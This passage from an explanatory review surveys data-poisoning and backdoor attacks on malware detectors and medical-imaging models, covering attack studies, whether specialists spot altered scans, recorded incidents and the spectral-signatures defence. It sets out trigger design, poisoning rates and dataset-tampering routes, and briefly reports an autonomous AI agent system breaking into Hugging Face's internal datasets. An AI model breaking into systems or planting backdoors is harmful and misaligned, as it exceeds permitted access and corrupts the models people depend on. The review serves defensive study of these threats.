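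Shapira and colleagues also claim that their attack outperforms Severi and colleagues' by 16% at a 4% poisoning rate when neither attacker can freely choose the features. They describe the earlier attack as tailored to an artificial setting, which is only partly fair, since Severi and colleagues tested the 17-feature version on working programs.

### Protecting only the attacker's own malware

In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed a trigger to work only when a file also has the features typical of the attacker's own malware family. They point out that malware authors have little reason to protect their competitors' work, and that a backdoor that protects everyone's malware is easier to detect. They also tested the same trigger on other malware.

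To find such a trigger, the attacker repeatedly adjusts it and retrains a private copy of the detector. Each version of the trigger scores higher for hiding the attacker's malware family and lower for hiding other malware, making harmless apps look malicious, or changing too many features.

The dataset contained 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, and two-thirds of them formed the training set. The attack altered 0.1% of that set, or about 100 harmless apps. The table gives attack success rates for three of the ten families tested. The first two columns of results come from changing feature values directly, and the last two from changes that the researchers could make in working apps.

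| Attacker's family | Own malware | Other malware with the trigger | Own malware, workable changes | Other malware, workable changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% | 92.5% | 13.3% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% | 79.1% | 4.1% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 50.0% | 92.0% | 41.8% |

The attack hid the target family well in most cases but was not always selective. In the least selective case, the Cussul family, the trigger also hid 66.3% of other malware. Yang and colleagues found that Cussul and Tencentprotect shared many features with other malware, which made it hard to find a trigger that affected only the target family.

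To change working apps, the researchers borrowed pieces of code from harmless apps. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features, and each piece could also change other features. Even so, the success rates for Mobisec and Tencentprotect fell only slightly. The much lower rate for Leadbolt may be because its trigger shrank from 18 features to six.

In the main tests, the attacker had all of the training data and a model of the same design as the target. When the attacker had only 10% of the data, the success rate was still 95% for Mobisec but fell to 75% for Leadbolt and 49% for Tencentprotect. The training and test sets mixed apps from all dates, so the results don't show whether the trigger would still work as malware changed.

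Yang and colleagues tested MNTD, a detection method, against both their own attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, and Severi and colleagues' blended trigger. MNTD trains thousands of small models, half of them backdoored, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. Its AUROC was 0.919 against the blended trigger, where random guessing would score 0.5, so a trigger that evades filters on the training data can still be detectable in the finished model. Against Jigsaw Puzzle, its AUROC was no higher than 0.566.

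This comparison is uneven because the blended attack altered 4% of a Windows dataset, while Jigsaw Puzzle altered only 0.1% to 0.2% of an Android one. In a fairer comparison on the same Android data, MNTD detected an ordinary backdoor with a score of 0.960. Selectivity therefore probably makes a backdoor harder to detect, although MNTD also had better information about the ordinary backdoor's likely features.

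### Do the results hold on newer data?

Severi and colleagues' attack still works on EMBER2024, but only if the attacker chooses the right files to alter. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested it on a 2018 version of EMBER and on the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024. They altered 1% of each training set and used only 17 to 19 features that an attacker could plausibly edit. The table shows attack success rates when they altered random harmless files and when they altered harmless files that resembled malware. The final column gives the share of altered files that isolation forest found in the second case.

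| Trigger | 2018, random | 2018, malware-like | 2024, random | 2024, malware-like | Found by filter, 2024, malware-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-out (rare values) | 77.7% | 97.9% | 15.7% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Stand-out (uninformative values) | 69.7% | 98.9% | 15.4% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Blended | 46.9% | 86.9% | 7.2% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| New mixed method | 28.8% | 79.3% | 11.4% | 98.9% | 10.3% |

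The new mixed method looks for uninformative values that tend to occur together. With malware-like files, it was almost as successful as the stand-out triggers on the newer data, yet the filter found only a tenth of the altered files. In Severi and colleagues' tests, the attacker had to choose between a trigger that worked and one that was hard to find. Utomo and colleagues' results suggest that defenders have largely lost the protection this trade-off gave them.

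The large gap between random and malware-like files fits the earlier argument about prediction errors, since malware-like files are harder to classify as harmless. The gap also matters for hiding a trigger in an open-source library, because the attacker wouldn't control which programs used the library, and the altered files might be closer to a random selection.

Utomo and colleagues changed only rows of numbers, tested one type of detector and repeated each test three times. The 72.3% result for the blended trigger is a rough estimate because its standard deviation is 17.5 points.

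In *RAMP*, another study from 2026, Xin, Zhang and colleagues altered real Windows files to attack neural networks that read a program's raw bytes instead of a table of features. They first changed harmless programs so that they looked more like malware to a detector, then added a trigger. Turner and colleagues had used the same principle to strengthen their clean-label attack on images.

The researchers altered 320 of the 32,000 files in the training set, or 1%. Against a detector called MalConv, the trigger alone succeeded about 5% of the time. With the extra changes, it succeeded 65% or 73% of the time, depending on where the researchers put them, though results varied by around 20 percentage points between runs. Against a newer version of the detector, it succeeded only about 14% of the time. But a trigger that an earlier team had designed specifically to fool detectors succeeded against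 the newer version 65% of the time by itself and over 99% of the time with the extra changes.

They also checked whether the altered files would still get the right label. They submitted 200 to VirusTotal, where an average of about 0.5 antivirus engines flagged each file. Only 1% reached the five detections that EMBER2024 requires for a malware label. At least half of the 200 must have had no detections. EMBER2024's builders discarded files with only a few detections, so they would probably have left out some of the rest.

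Xin and colleagues confirmed that 2,000 altered files still had a valid structure, but didn't run them. Some of Severi and colleagues' malware stopped working, which suggests that checking the structure is not enough.

### Altering files before or after labelling

In nearly all of these attacks, the attacker submits the altered file before antivirus engines label it. An attacker who alters a finished dataset has more freedom, but also leaves evidence that an outsider uploading a file would not.

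| | Altered before labelling | Altered after labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An account that can submit files | Write access to the dataset |
| Labels | The engines decide them | The attacker can change them |
| Choice of files | Those the attacker can obtain | Any record in the dataset |
| Programs that must work | The uploaded files and the later malware | Only the later malware, if the dataset stores rows of numbers |
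| Match with a hash taken at labelling | Yes | No, if the hash covers the altered data |

The biggest difference is that the attacker controls the labels, and so can use dirty-label poisoning by adding the trigger to malware and labelling it harmless.

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, modified malware to evade a detector, labelled it as harmless and added it to the training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the share of such malware that evaded the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The attack didn't use a secret trigger, so its success rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

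An attacker who alters the finished data also avoids some of the technical restrictions. In a dataset like EMBER2024, they can change a program's row of numbers without producing a program that matches the new numbers. Utomo and colleagues changed rows, so their experiment is a more realistic test of this attacker than of someone who uploads files.

However, the malware that later uses the backdoor still has to run. An attacker could write an impossible combination of feature values into the training data but couldn't build a malicious program with it, so the trigger is still limited to about 17 editable features. An experiment that combined such a restricted trigger with false labels would most closely match tampering with a finished malware dataset. Severi and colleagues never changed labels, so their 41% to 44% success rates with 17 features probably understate what an attacker who can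 also change labels could do.

The attacker's extra freedom makes the changes easier to find, because an altered row won't match one recomputed from the original program. If an attacker had altered 1% of the rows, a user who recomputed 300 random rows would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered row. At the 0.1% used in Jigsaw Puzzle, the user would need to recompute about 3,000 for the same chance. Changed labels would still be hard to confirm. If the attacker had uploaded the files before labelling, the user could recompute every row and find no mismatches.

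## Whether expert review notices altered data

A user can check a row in a malware dataset by recomputing its features from the original program. A chest X-ray can't be recomputed this way, so if the developer has no trustworthy hash or earlier copy, a specialist has to look at the image again.

A second reading can catch dirty-label and label-only poisoning, because the label doesn't match the image. In clean-label poisoning, the radiologist sees a healthy lung and confirms the label. Only the trigger could reveal the attack, and radiologists are trained to look for disease rather than triggers.

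### Radiologists reading altered lung scans

The best-known test of whether specialists notice altered scans concerns diagnosis. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung cancer to a CT scan or removes it. The software cuts out a small cube of the scan, uses a neural network to fill in the middle to match the surrounding tissue, and pastes the cube back.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 scans. They read the first 80 without knowing that 30 had cancer added and 30 had cancer removed. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more, half of them altered.

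| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with added cancer that fooled the radiologists | 99% | 60% |
| Scans with removed cancer that fooled the radiologists | 94% | 87% |

The paper also gives rates of 70% and 90% after the warning, which appear to include results from an AI model that the attack always fooled. Both figures in the right-hand column are rough, because each comes from three people reading five scans. The 94% is also slightly uncertain, because the paper's detailed results come to 90% of patients or 95% of tumours.

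Before the warning, only one radiologist reported anything odd, which was some noise where the software had removed a tumour. Even after it, the three readers identified only two of 30 removals, and they wrongly reported removals at five of 23 untouched places. Cruder forgeries were much easier to spot. When the researchers pasted tumours into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

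None of this work tested the review of training data, where the radiologist has an existing label to compare with the image. If an attacker removed a tumour but left the label "cancer", a radiologist fooled by the removal would disagree with the label and so expose the tampering. If the attacker changed the label too, the radiologist would probably agree with it. But the scan would then be an apparently healthy image with a matching label, and adding a trigger to easy healthy images teaches a model very little.

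The untouched scans are more useful for judging whether a second reading would catch changed labels. Before the warning, the radiologists recognised cancer in 29 of 30 readings of scans from patients who had it, and never reported it in healthy patients. They would have contradicted almost every label changed from "cancer" to "healthy". However, each of these cancer patients had a nodule at least 10 mm across, and smaller ones would be easier to miss.

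### Asking specialists to find the fakes

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) came closer to a data review, because five breast radiologists judged whether each mammogram was real. Half of the 436 images had cancer added or removed. The radiologists then studied 100 altered images beside the originals and judged a new set of 440.

| Years of experience | Altered images recognised, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training | Minutes for the first 436 images |
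|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% | 61 |
| 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% | 100 |
| 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% | 57 |
| 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% | 51 |
| Under 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% | 136 |

The training helped two readers spot altered images and made one worse at it. The best reader was also the fastest, at about seven seconds an image. Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding more radiologists would probably not have changed their results, because their three agreed closely on diagnoses. That is doubtful for spotting alterations, a separate skill in which the readers here varied widely.

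Other researchers have tested fully synthetic images. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the AI-generated images before they were told that the set contained any. Once told, they averaged 75% accuracy, and years of experience made no difference. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts*, ten radiologists and five orthopaedic surgeons averaged 61% accuracy on knee X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. A wholly synthetic image may contain flaws anywhere, so these results don't show how often a specialist would notice a small mark on a real one.

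Image size also affects what reviewers notice. In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, radiologists told real chest X-rays from synthetic ones with 71% accuracy at 512 by 512 pixels, but did no better than chance at 128 by 128. A careful review would include both the full-size and shrunken images, because some attacks appear only after the developer shrinks the image, while shrinking may hide other signs of tampering.

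### Tests with real triggers

There appears to be no published test in which specialists looked for backdoor triggers in medical images. With ordinary pictures, whether people notice the changes depends heavily on the attack. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) recreated 20 attacks, ten of them backdoors, and collected over 30,000 human judgements. Most of the attacks changed the pictures visibly. Liu and colleagues also point out that researchers who call an attack invisible have rarely tested this on people.

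But some triggers seem to be invisible. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people tried to pick the one altered picture in each group of five. They had learned what triggers typically look like, yet they did no better than chance. A real reviewer would have a harder task, because most groups of five images in a dataset would contain no altered image.

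A small test with medical texts gives some idea of how well reviewers do when altered data is rare. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two medical PhD candidates searched 200 texts for altered ones. Their average F1 score, which is 1 only if a reader finds every altered text and raises no false alarms, was 0.49 when 20 texts were altered and 0.09 when two were. Some of that drop is inevitable, because the same number of false alarms lowers the score more when fewer texts are altered. The texts were for a system that looks up documents, not for training a model, but image reviewers would face the same problem.

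### When a changed label looks like a mistake

Specialists also disagree about unaltered images, so a wrong label isn't proof of tampering. Mirsky and colleagues measured agreement among their three radiologists and the AI model with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa for agreement between two readers was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. If they would agree half the time by chance, this would mean they agreed on 92% of cases.

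Disagreement about individual nodules was more common. In the untouched scans of the first trial, the three radiologists missed two, four and three of the 23 nodules that earlier annotators had marked, a combined miss rate of 13% (9 of 69).

Suppose the radiologist who labelled the 10,000 chest X-rays in the earlier example also missed 13% of nodules. Of the 2,000 images with a nodule, 260 would be labelled "no nodule" by mistake. An attacker who changed another 100 would raise the total to 360, so nearly three-quarters of the false labels that a reviewer found would be the radiologist's own mistakes. The 13% rate comes from CT scans. A vote among several readers should lower it, although they may all miss the same faint nodules.

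The reviewer would do better to look for a pattern in the mislabelled images. Honest misses should mostly involve faint nodules, whereas an attacker who picked images at random would also mislabel obvious ones. In dirty-label poisoning, the mislabelled images would also share a trigger. A careful attacker could change only the labels of borderline nodules, but that would weaken the attack, because the model's errors on those images would be smaller.

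### How many records to reread

Suppose an attacker has altered 100 records in a dataset of 100,000, and specialists reread a random sample of n records. The chance that the sample contains none of the altered ones is about

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance that a sample contains no altered images falls to 5% when the sample size is about 3,000. A sample of 700, roughly the size of Oakden-Rayner's audit, would have only an even chance of including at least one.

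The reviewer must also recognise the altered record. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance of detection per rereading falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and a 95% chance of at least one detection requires about 30,000 rereadings. The table converts these numbers into working time, using the 10 minutes that radiologists spent on each CT scan in the study by Mirsky and colleagues.

| Altered records the reviewer recognises | Rereadings for a 95% chance of a detection | Specialist time |
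|---|---|---|
| All | About 3,000 | 500 hours |
| Half | About 6,000 | 1,000 hours |
| One in ten | About 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| One in 20 | About 60,000 | 10,000 hours |

If the reviewer recognises fewer than about 3% of altered items, even rereading the whole dataset won't give a 95% chance of detection. The first row is a fair guess for dirty-label changes to obvious tumours, while a faint clean-label trigger could belong in the last row or below it.

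Reviewing 3,000 mammograms would take between 6 and 16 hours at the speeds in Zhou and colleagues' test. Fully analysing 3,000 files for malware would take one expert 15 years of full-time work, at the estimate cited earlier of 10 hours a file.

False alarms make the check harder. Zhou and colleagues also showed their readers 100 unaltered mammograms without saying whether they were real, and the readers recognised only 53 to 92 of them as real, depending on the reader. At the best reader's rate, a reviewer checking a sample of 3,000 images would doubt about 240 real ones, while the sample would contain only about three altered ones. Even if the reviewer confirmed one of those, nearly all of the other altered records would still be in the dataset. To find them, the developer would need to identify the trigger and search for it.

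### Ranking the labels first

When records are sampled at random, specialists spend most of their time on good ones. A program could instead rank the labels by how suspicious they look. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this against Jha and colleagues' label-only attack, which changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels. They ranked every label, but then deleted the most suspicious pictures automatically instead of having people review them.

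Their ranking used DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, to turn each picture into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists for each class and gave every picture a score:

score = similarity to the closest class average − similarity to its labelled class's average

A picture of a truck labelled "deer" gets a high score because it resembles the average truck more than the average deer. About 92% of the pictures scored zero in a basic version of the audit, because their own class was the closest match. The results below come from an improved version that recalculates each average without the pictures furthest from it.

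| | Attack to make trucks look like deer | Attack to make dogs look like cats |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures deleted to catch 90% of the changed labels | 1,419 | 3,432 |
| Correctly labelled pictures among them | 69 | 2,082 |
| Attack success rate without the audit | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Pictures deleted in the retraining test | 2,981 | 2,728 |
| Attack success rate after retraining | 0.2% | 24.3% |

Dey and Islam had to know which labels were false to find the 90% point in the first two rows, and a real defender wouldn't know that. The results still suggest that ranking could save reviewers a lot of work. A reviewer who reread the top 1,419 pictures in the truck attack would find false labels on 95% of them, compared with 3% in a random sample.

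The audit was much less effective when the two classes looked alike. After retraining, the model still classified about 24% of dog images with the trigger as cats, compared with 6% for a model trained on correct labels. Two other attacks on similar classes also still succeeded about 24% of the time.

The audit also found far fewer changed labels when the attacker knew how it worked. In one test on dogs and cats, it recovered only 1.4% of them. However, the attacker had to give up the most useful label changes to avoid detection. In a retraining test against such an attacker, the attack's success rate was again about 24%, only four or five points lower than without the audit. Dey and Islam's attacker could choose which labels to change but could not redesign the false labels, so a more capable attacker might do better.

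Dey and Islam also tried a simpler check that compares each label with those of the most similar pictures. Its performance depended heavily on the image model. On the dog and cat attack, its AUROC was 0.967 with DINOv2 but 0.546, barely better than guessing, with a model trained on the altered labels. That model had already learned to fit the false labels. A hospital that ranks its records for review should therefore avoid a model trained on the suspect dataset.

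Dey and Islam didn't test medical scans, and they warn that DINOv2 may not group them usefully because it learned from web images similar to those in CIFAR-10. In a medical dataset, specialists' honest mistakes would also rank highly, but clean-label poisoned images probably wouldn't, because they match their labels.

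## What has been recorded outside the laboratory

In the experiments so far, researchers altered the data themselves. Recorded incidents can show whether anyone else has done so. These incidents fall into three groups by how far the intruder got: access to data, alteration of data, and a backdoor in a deployed model (one that a hospital or security company uses). Access doesn't prove alteration, because a thief can copy a dataset without changing it. Altered data can also make a model worse without giving anyone a secret trigger.

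### A breach at a supplier of expert-made data

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026, hackers added malicious code to LiteLLM, an open-source library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The code collected login credentials from companies that used the library. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Fortune).

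Most of the other statements about the breach come from people outside Mercor. The table draws on Nolan's article and, for the lawsuits, on PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

| Statement | Who made it | Mercor's response |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| Hackers obtained up to 4 terabytes of data, including source code and database records | Lapsus$, an extortion gang | No answer to Fortune's questions about the gang's claims |
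| The breach may have compromised customers' datasets and details of their AI projects | Unconfirmed reports online | Not confirmed |
| The breach exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots | Plaintiffs in at least seven lawsuits | Disputes the lawsuits' claims |

Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make some theft plausible, but an extortion gang has reason to exaggerate how much it took. The reported amounts also differ. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks computer attacks, listed 939 gigabytes of source code within a claimed total of about 4 terabytes. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* put the gang's claim at hundreds of gigabytes. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident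 tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reported that Mercor had not confirmed at the time that any data had left its systems.

Neither Nolan nor Smalley mentions altered data. Social Media Today raised it only as a possibility, writing that the attack "could have compromised data integrity". It also reported that Meta had paused its contracts with Mercor, and Meta later confirmed the pause and said it was investigating. The pause isn't evidence that anyone changed a training record, because a customer might stop work simply to protect its own secrets.

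On the public evidence, Mercor therefore belongs in the access group. The hackers could have changed labels or files only if the stolen credentials let them write to a dataset. Read access would have been enough to copy it. To find out whether anything was changed, Mercor or its customers would have to compare the current records with copies made before the breach.

A stolen dataset could also help a later attacker, even if the thief changed nothing. The *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack on Android malware hid some families far less reliably when the attacker had only a tenth of the training data. With a stolen dataset, an outsider could design a trigger as well as an insider could, but would still need a way to get altered records into the training data.

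In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into the dataset-sharing platform Hugging Face and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### Getting into hospital image systems

Mirsky and colleagues, whose altered lung scans fooled radiologists, also tested whether an outsider could access scans in a real hospital. With the hospital's permission, they entered its radiology department at night and connected a small device to the network. The device intercepted a test scan of a medical dummy as it left the CT scanner, and the researchers found that the network carried the images without effective encryption.

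This was a test of one hospital, so it can't show how many others have the same weakness. It does support something Chang and colleagues assumed but did not test, that an intruder could get into a hospital's imaging systems. However, an intruder in this position would alter a scan before any radiologist saw it, so a hash taken after labelling wouldn't reveal the change.

An attacker can reach some image servers over the internet without visiting the hospital. Mirsky and colleagues found about 2,700 medical imaging systems connected directly to the internet. In a later survey, *Millions of Patient Records at Risk* (2023), researchers at the German security company Aplite found more than 3,800 servers in over 110 countries that exposed information about some 16 million patients. The two searches were not designed to be compared, so the higher number doesn't show that the problem grew.

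These counts measure exposure, which is weaker evidence than a recorded intrusion. Outsiders who can view images on a server may still be unable to change them. Many of the servers probably hold images that are used for patient care and will never become part of a training set.

An exposed archive matters more when a dataset takes its labels from old medical records. CheXpert's training labels came from reports that radiologists had already written. If a hospital built a dataset from its archive in the same way, an intruder could alter an X-ray after the radiologist had written the report, and so after labelling, but before anyone had assembled the dataset. To detect the change, the hospital would need a hash from the day the radiologist read the image, because a hash taken at export would be of the altered version.

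### Misleading files sent to antivirus companies

The clearest records of altered data come from the malware industry, where companies routinely share suspicious files and each other's opinions of them.

MITRE, a US non-profit, includes one such case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has a copy of the entry. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time, the timestamp recorded when a program is built. The researchers concluded that someone had used software to produce many variants of one original file.

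Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study* contains a copy of MITRE's original text. According to that text, several antivirus companies began to classify the variants as ransomware even though most of them wouldn't run, and the variants poisoned the data used to train models to recognise this ransomware family.

The case shows that misleading files reached the shared data and that companies labelled them as malware. It is much weaker evidence about the effect on models, because AVID's account includes no test of a model before and after the submissions. The account also doesn't identify the sender or a motive. Many near-identical files could give one program's quirks too much weight in training, but that is different from teaching a model to respond to a secret trigger.

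The sender added new files and let the antivirus engines label them, as the attacker in Severi and colleagues' paper would, rather than tampering with data after it was labelled. A rule like EMBER2024's doesn't check whether a program runs, so a broken file can become a malware example once five engines flag it.

### Who doctored the harmless files?

A larger set of incidents visibly affected customers' computers. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a reprint of an August 2015 Reuters report, contains three claims with very different levels of support.

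The best-supported case is an experiment that Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, openly described in 2010. It created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared all ten files dangerous, apparently copying Kaspersky's verdict without checking it.

This is a serious problem for datasets that label files by counting antivirus detections. Fourteen is well above the five detections that EMBER2024 requires. Its builders left out engines known to be related, but a company that quietly copies a competitor would still look independent. One false detection could therefore meet the five-detection requirement if enough companies copied it.

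There is also good evidence that someone sent doctored files to antivirus companies. In March 2013, Microsoft's customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined harmless printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who directed the company's malware research, took about six hours to find the cause. Someone had put malicious code into a copy of a legitimate printer file, and Microsoft had classified the copy as malware. Its program then wrongly detected the original as malware too.

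Over the following months, Batchelder's team found hundreds, then thousands, of good files that someone had altered to look bad. Avast also found doctored network drivers in many language versions. A former AVG executive described waves of bad samples that usually arrived four times a year for about four years, until early 2013. Kaspersky said that in November 2012 an unknown party had tricked it, too, into flagging files from the Steam gaming platform and two internet companies.

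The claim about who was responsible is much weaker. Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had run a secret campaign against Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others for more than ten years, partly to punish competitors it thought were copying its work. They declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Kaspersky denied the whole allegation, and Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the printer file.

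Krebs on Security (2015), a security news site, added an account from the chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor. He said both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors that blindly accepted other firms' malware reports. His account supports the claim that Kaspersky ran tests, which it had already acknowledged for the ten files. It carries some weight because he admitted that his own company had done the same. But testing whether vendors copy reports is different from trying to damage customers' computers, and his account doesn't establish who sent the thousands of doctored files.

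Whoever sent the altered files, the printer incident goes further than the other cases because the files changed the decisions of a product in use. It resembles a backdoor in that the sender seems to have chosen particular files for the product to misjudge, but the sender had no separate pattern that could be added to other files to produce the same mistake. The effect was also the reverse of that in the malware experiments, where the attacker wanted malicious files to pass as harmless.

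It is unclear whether the incident involved machine learning. Antivirus programs also compare files with stored descriptions of known malware, and a badly chosen description could cause the same false alarm. The incident is strong evidence that people have poisoned shared malware data, but it doesn't show much about how a trained model would respond.

Security executives told Reuters that antivirus companies had since become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and spent more on removing false alarms. A former AVG executive said the bad samples stopped after the company introduced special filters and improved its detection engine. Kaspersky's ten-file result therefore isn't a reliable measure of how easily false labels spread today.

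### Replacing images through expired web domains

An outsider can sometimes alter a dataset without breaking into any system. Publishers of very large image collections often distribute a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, and each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. If the owner of a website lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy the name and put different images at the same addresses. Developers who download the collection after that get the new images with the original captions.

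In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that an attacker with $60 could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M in 2022. That is about 40,000 of the collection's roughly 400 million captioned images. The figure was similar for COYO-700M, another large collection.

The researchers established that outsiders could have replaced the images in either dataset. They looked for signs that anyone had done so and found none. They didn't poison the datasets themselves, so their measurement doesn't show how well a backdoor planted this way would work.

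After the researchers warned them, several of the datasets' maintainers published cryptographic hashes of the original images, and a widely used download program added an option to check the hashes. This check rejects replacement images, but it also rejects harmless images that the website has since resized or compressed. It doesn't detect an image that was already wrong when the maintainer computed the hash.

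This attack doesn't apply to VinDr-CXR, which distributes the X-ray files themselves. EMBER2024 gives users hashes for looking up the original programs, so a substituted program wouldn't match its hash. A medical collection that linked to pictures on other websites would be vulnerable. If someone replaced a picture, the specialist's label would still describe the original, which the developer might never see.

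### Backdoors in deployed models

As reported, none of these cases involved a backdoor in a deployed medical model or malware detector. The table shows how far each case went and how it became known.

| Case | Furthest point reached | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Access to its systems; theft claimed but not confirmed | The LiteLLM compromise and the hackers' claims |
| Hugging Face | Access to internal datasets | The company's own monitoring |
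| Hospital network test | Access to scans, with permission | The researchers published it |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal | Misleading files in shared data | A sudden rise in reports |
| Doctored harmless files | Wrong decisions by products in use | Customers' complaints and company investigations |
| Expired domains | An opportunity to replace images | The researchers measured it |

In the two cases where someone altered real data, people investigated after thousands of similar files arrived or harmless software stopped working. A backdoor might cause neither effect, and MITRE warns in its entry *Poison Training Data* that weaknesses planted by poisoning training data "may not be easily detectable".

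Even when an attacker used the trigger, the result could look like an ordinary mistake. Models trained on unaltered data also miss nodules, so a hospital that found one missed nodule would have little reason to suspect sabotage. A security company that found missed malware would probably add the file to its next training set, which could weaken the backdoor before anyone knew it existed.

Investigations may also fail to establish whether anyone tampered with the data. After a breach, companies and lawyers tend to focus on stolen information, as the lawsuits against Mercor do. Writing about the Hugging Face intrusion on his personal website, Dubach points out that finding no unauthorised software release doesn't prove that the intruder lacked write access. Similarly, "no evidence of tampering" means little unless investigators had a trustworthy earlier copy or hashes to compare with the data.

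A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the absence of public reports can tell us. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has planted a backdoor in a deployed medical or malware model, and that the public would learn of it only 5% of the time. Assume also that there are no false reports. If no report appears, the chance that a backdoor exists becomes

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5%

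The estimate barely changes from 10%. If the public would learn of a backdoor 80% of the time, the same lack of reports would reduce the estimate to about 2.2%. Nobody has measured the discovery rate, but it is probably low because triggers are hard to notice.

A lack of reports isn't evidence of hidden backdoors either. Attackers may have easier ways to get what they want. An extortion gang can demand money for stolen data as soon as it has a copy, whereas a backdoor is useful only after someone trains a model on the altered data, deploys it and gives it an input with the trigger. Malware authors can also try to evade a detector without altering its training data, and some of Košťál and Jureček's modified malware evaded detection this way.

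## Tests for altered data and backdoored models

A developer can test the dataset or the trained model directly to find attacks less conspicuous than the antivirus incidents. Most tests of the data look for examples that a network processes differently from the rest of their class, even though it classifies them the same way.

### Finding the outliers in each class

A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, before classifying it. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found that triggers leave a trace in these features. The trigger alone is enough to predict the target class, so training amplifies its effect until the altered images can be separated from the others by their features. Testing the raw pixels didn't work, because ordinary differences between images hid the trigger.

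The spectral signatures test has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
2. For each class, collect the features of every image and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each image by how far it lies along that direction, squared.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch.

If r is an image's list of features, m is the class average and v is the direction of greatest variation, the score is

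score = ((r − m) · v)²

The defender has to guess the largest number of images an attacker could have altered, and the test removes 1.5 times that many images from every class.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures, each containing a trigger, to a class of 5,000. One removal step usually left fewer than ten of the added pictures. In the worst of their main results, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%.

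They also proved that the test works if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the altered share of the class and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. If 5% of the class is altered, this guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart. At 1%, it requires about 24σ. The test may work with smaller gaps, but the formula shows why a small attack is harder to find.

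### What the test removes by mistake

Suppose a developer believes that an attacker altered at most 50 images in a class of 5,000. The test removes 75 images, of which at least 25 are unaltered. Because the developer doesn't know which class is the target, they apply the test to every class. A dataset with ten such classes therefore loses 750 images, all of them unaltered if nobody has attacked it.

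The mistakes matter more in medicine because the test removes the most unusual images in each class, and these could be rare presentations of a disease. Suppose that 60 of 5,000 pneumonia X-rays (1.2%) show a rare form, and that the greatest variation in the class is between those 60 and the rest. The test could then remove all 60 and have room to remove only 15 altered images. The new model might miss the rare form completely, yet its accuracy on pneumonia would fall by at most 1.2 percentage points if the rare form were equally common in the evaluation images.

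Tran and colleagues tried a mixed class by combining cats and dogs into "pets". The test removed every altered picture from the combined class. But cats and dogs each made up half of it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a subgroup that makes up only 1% of its class.

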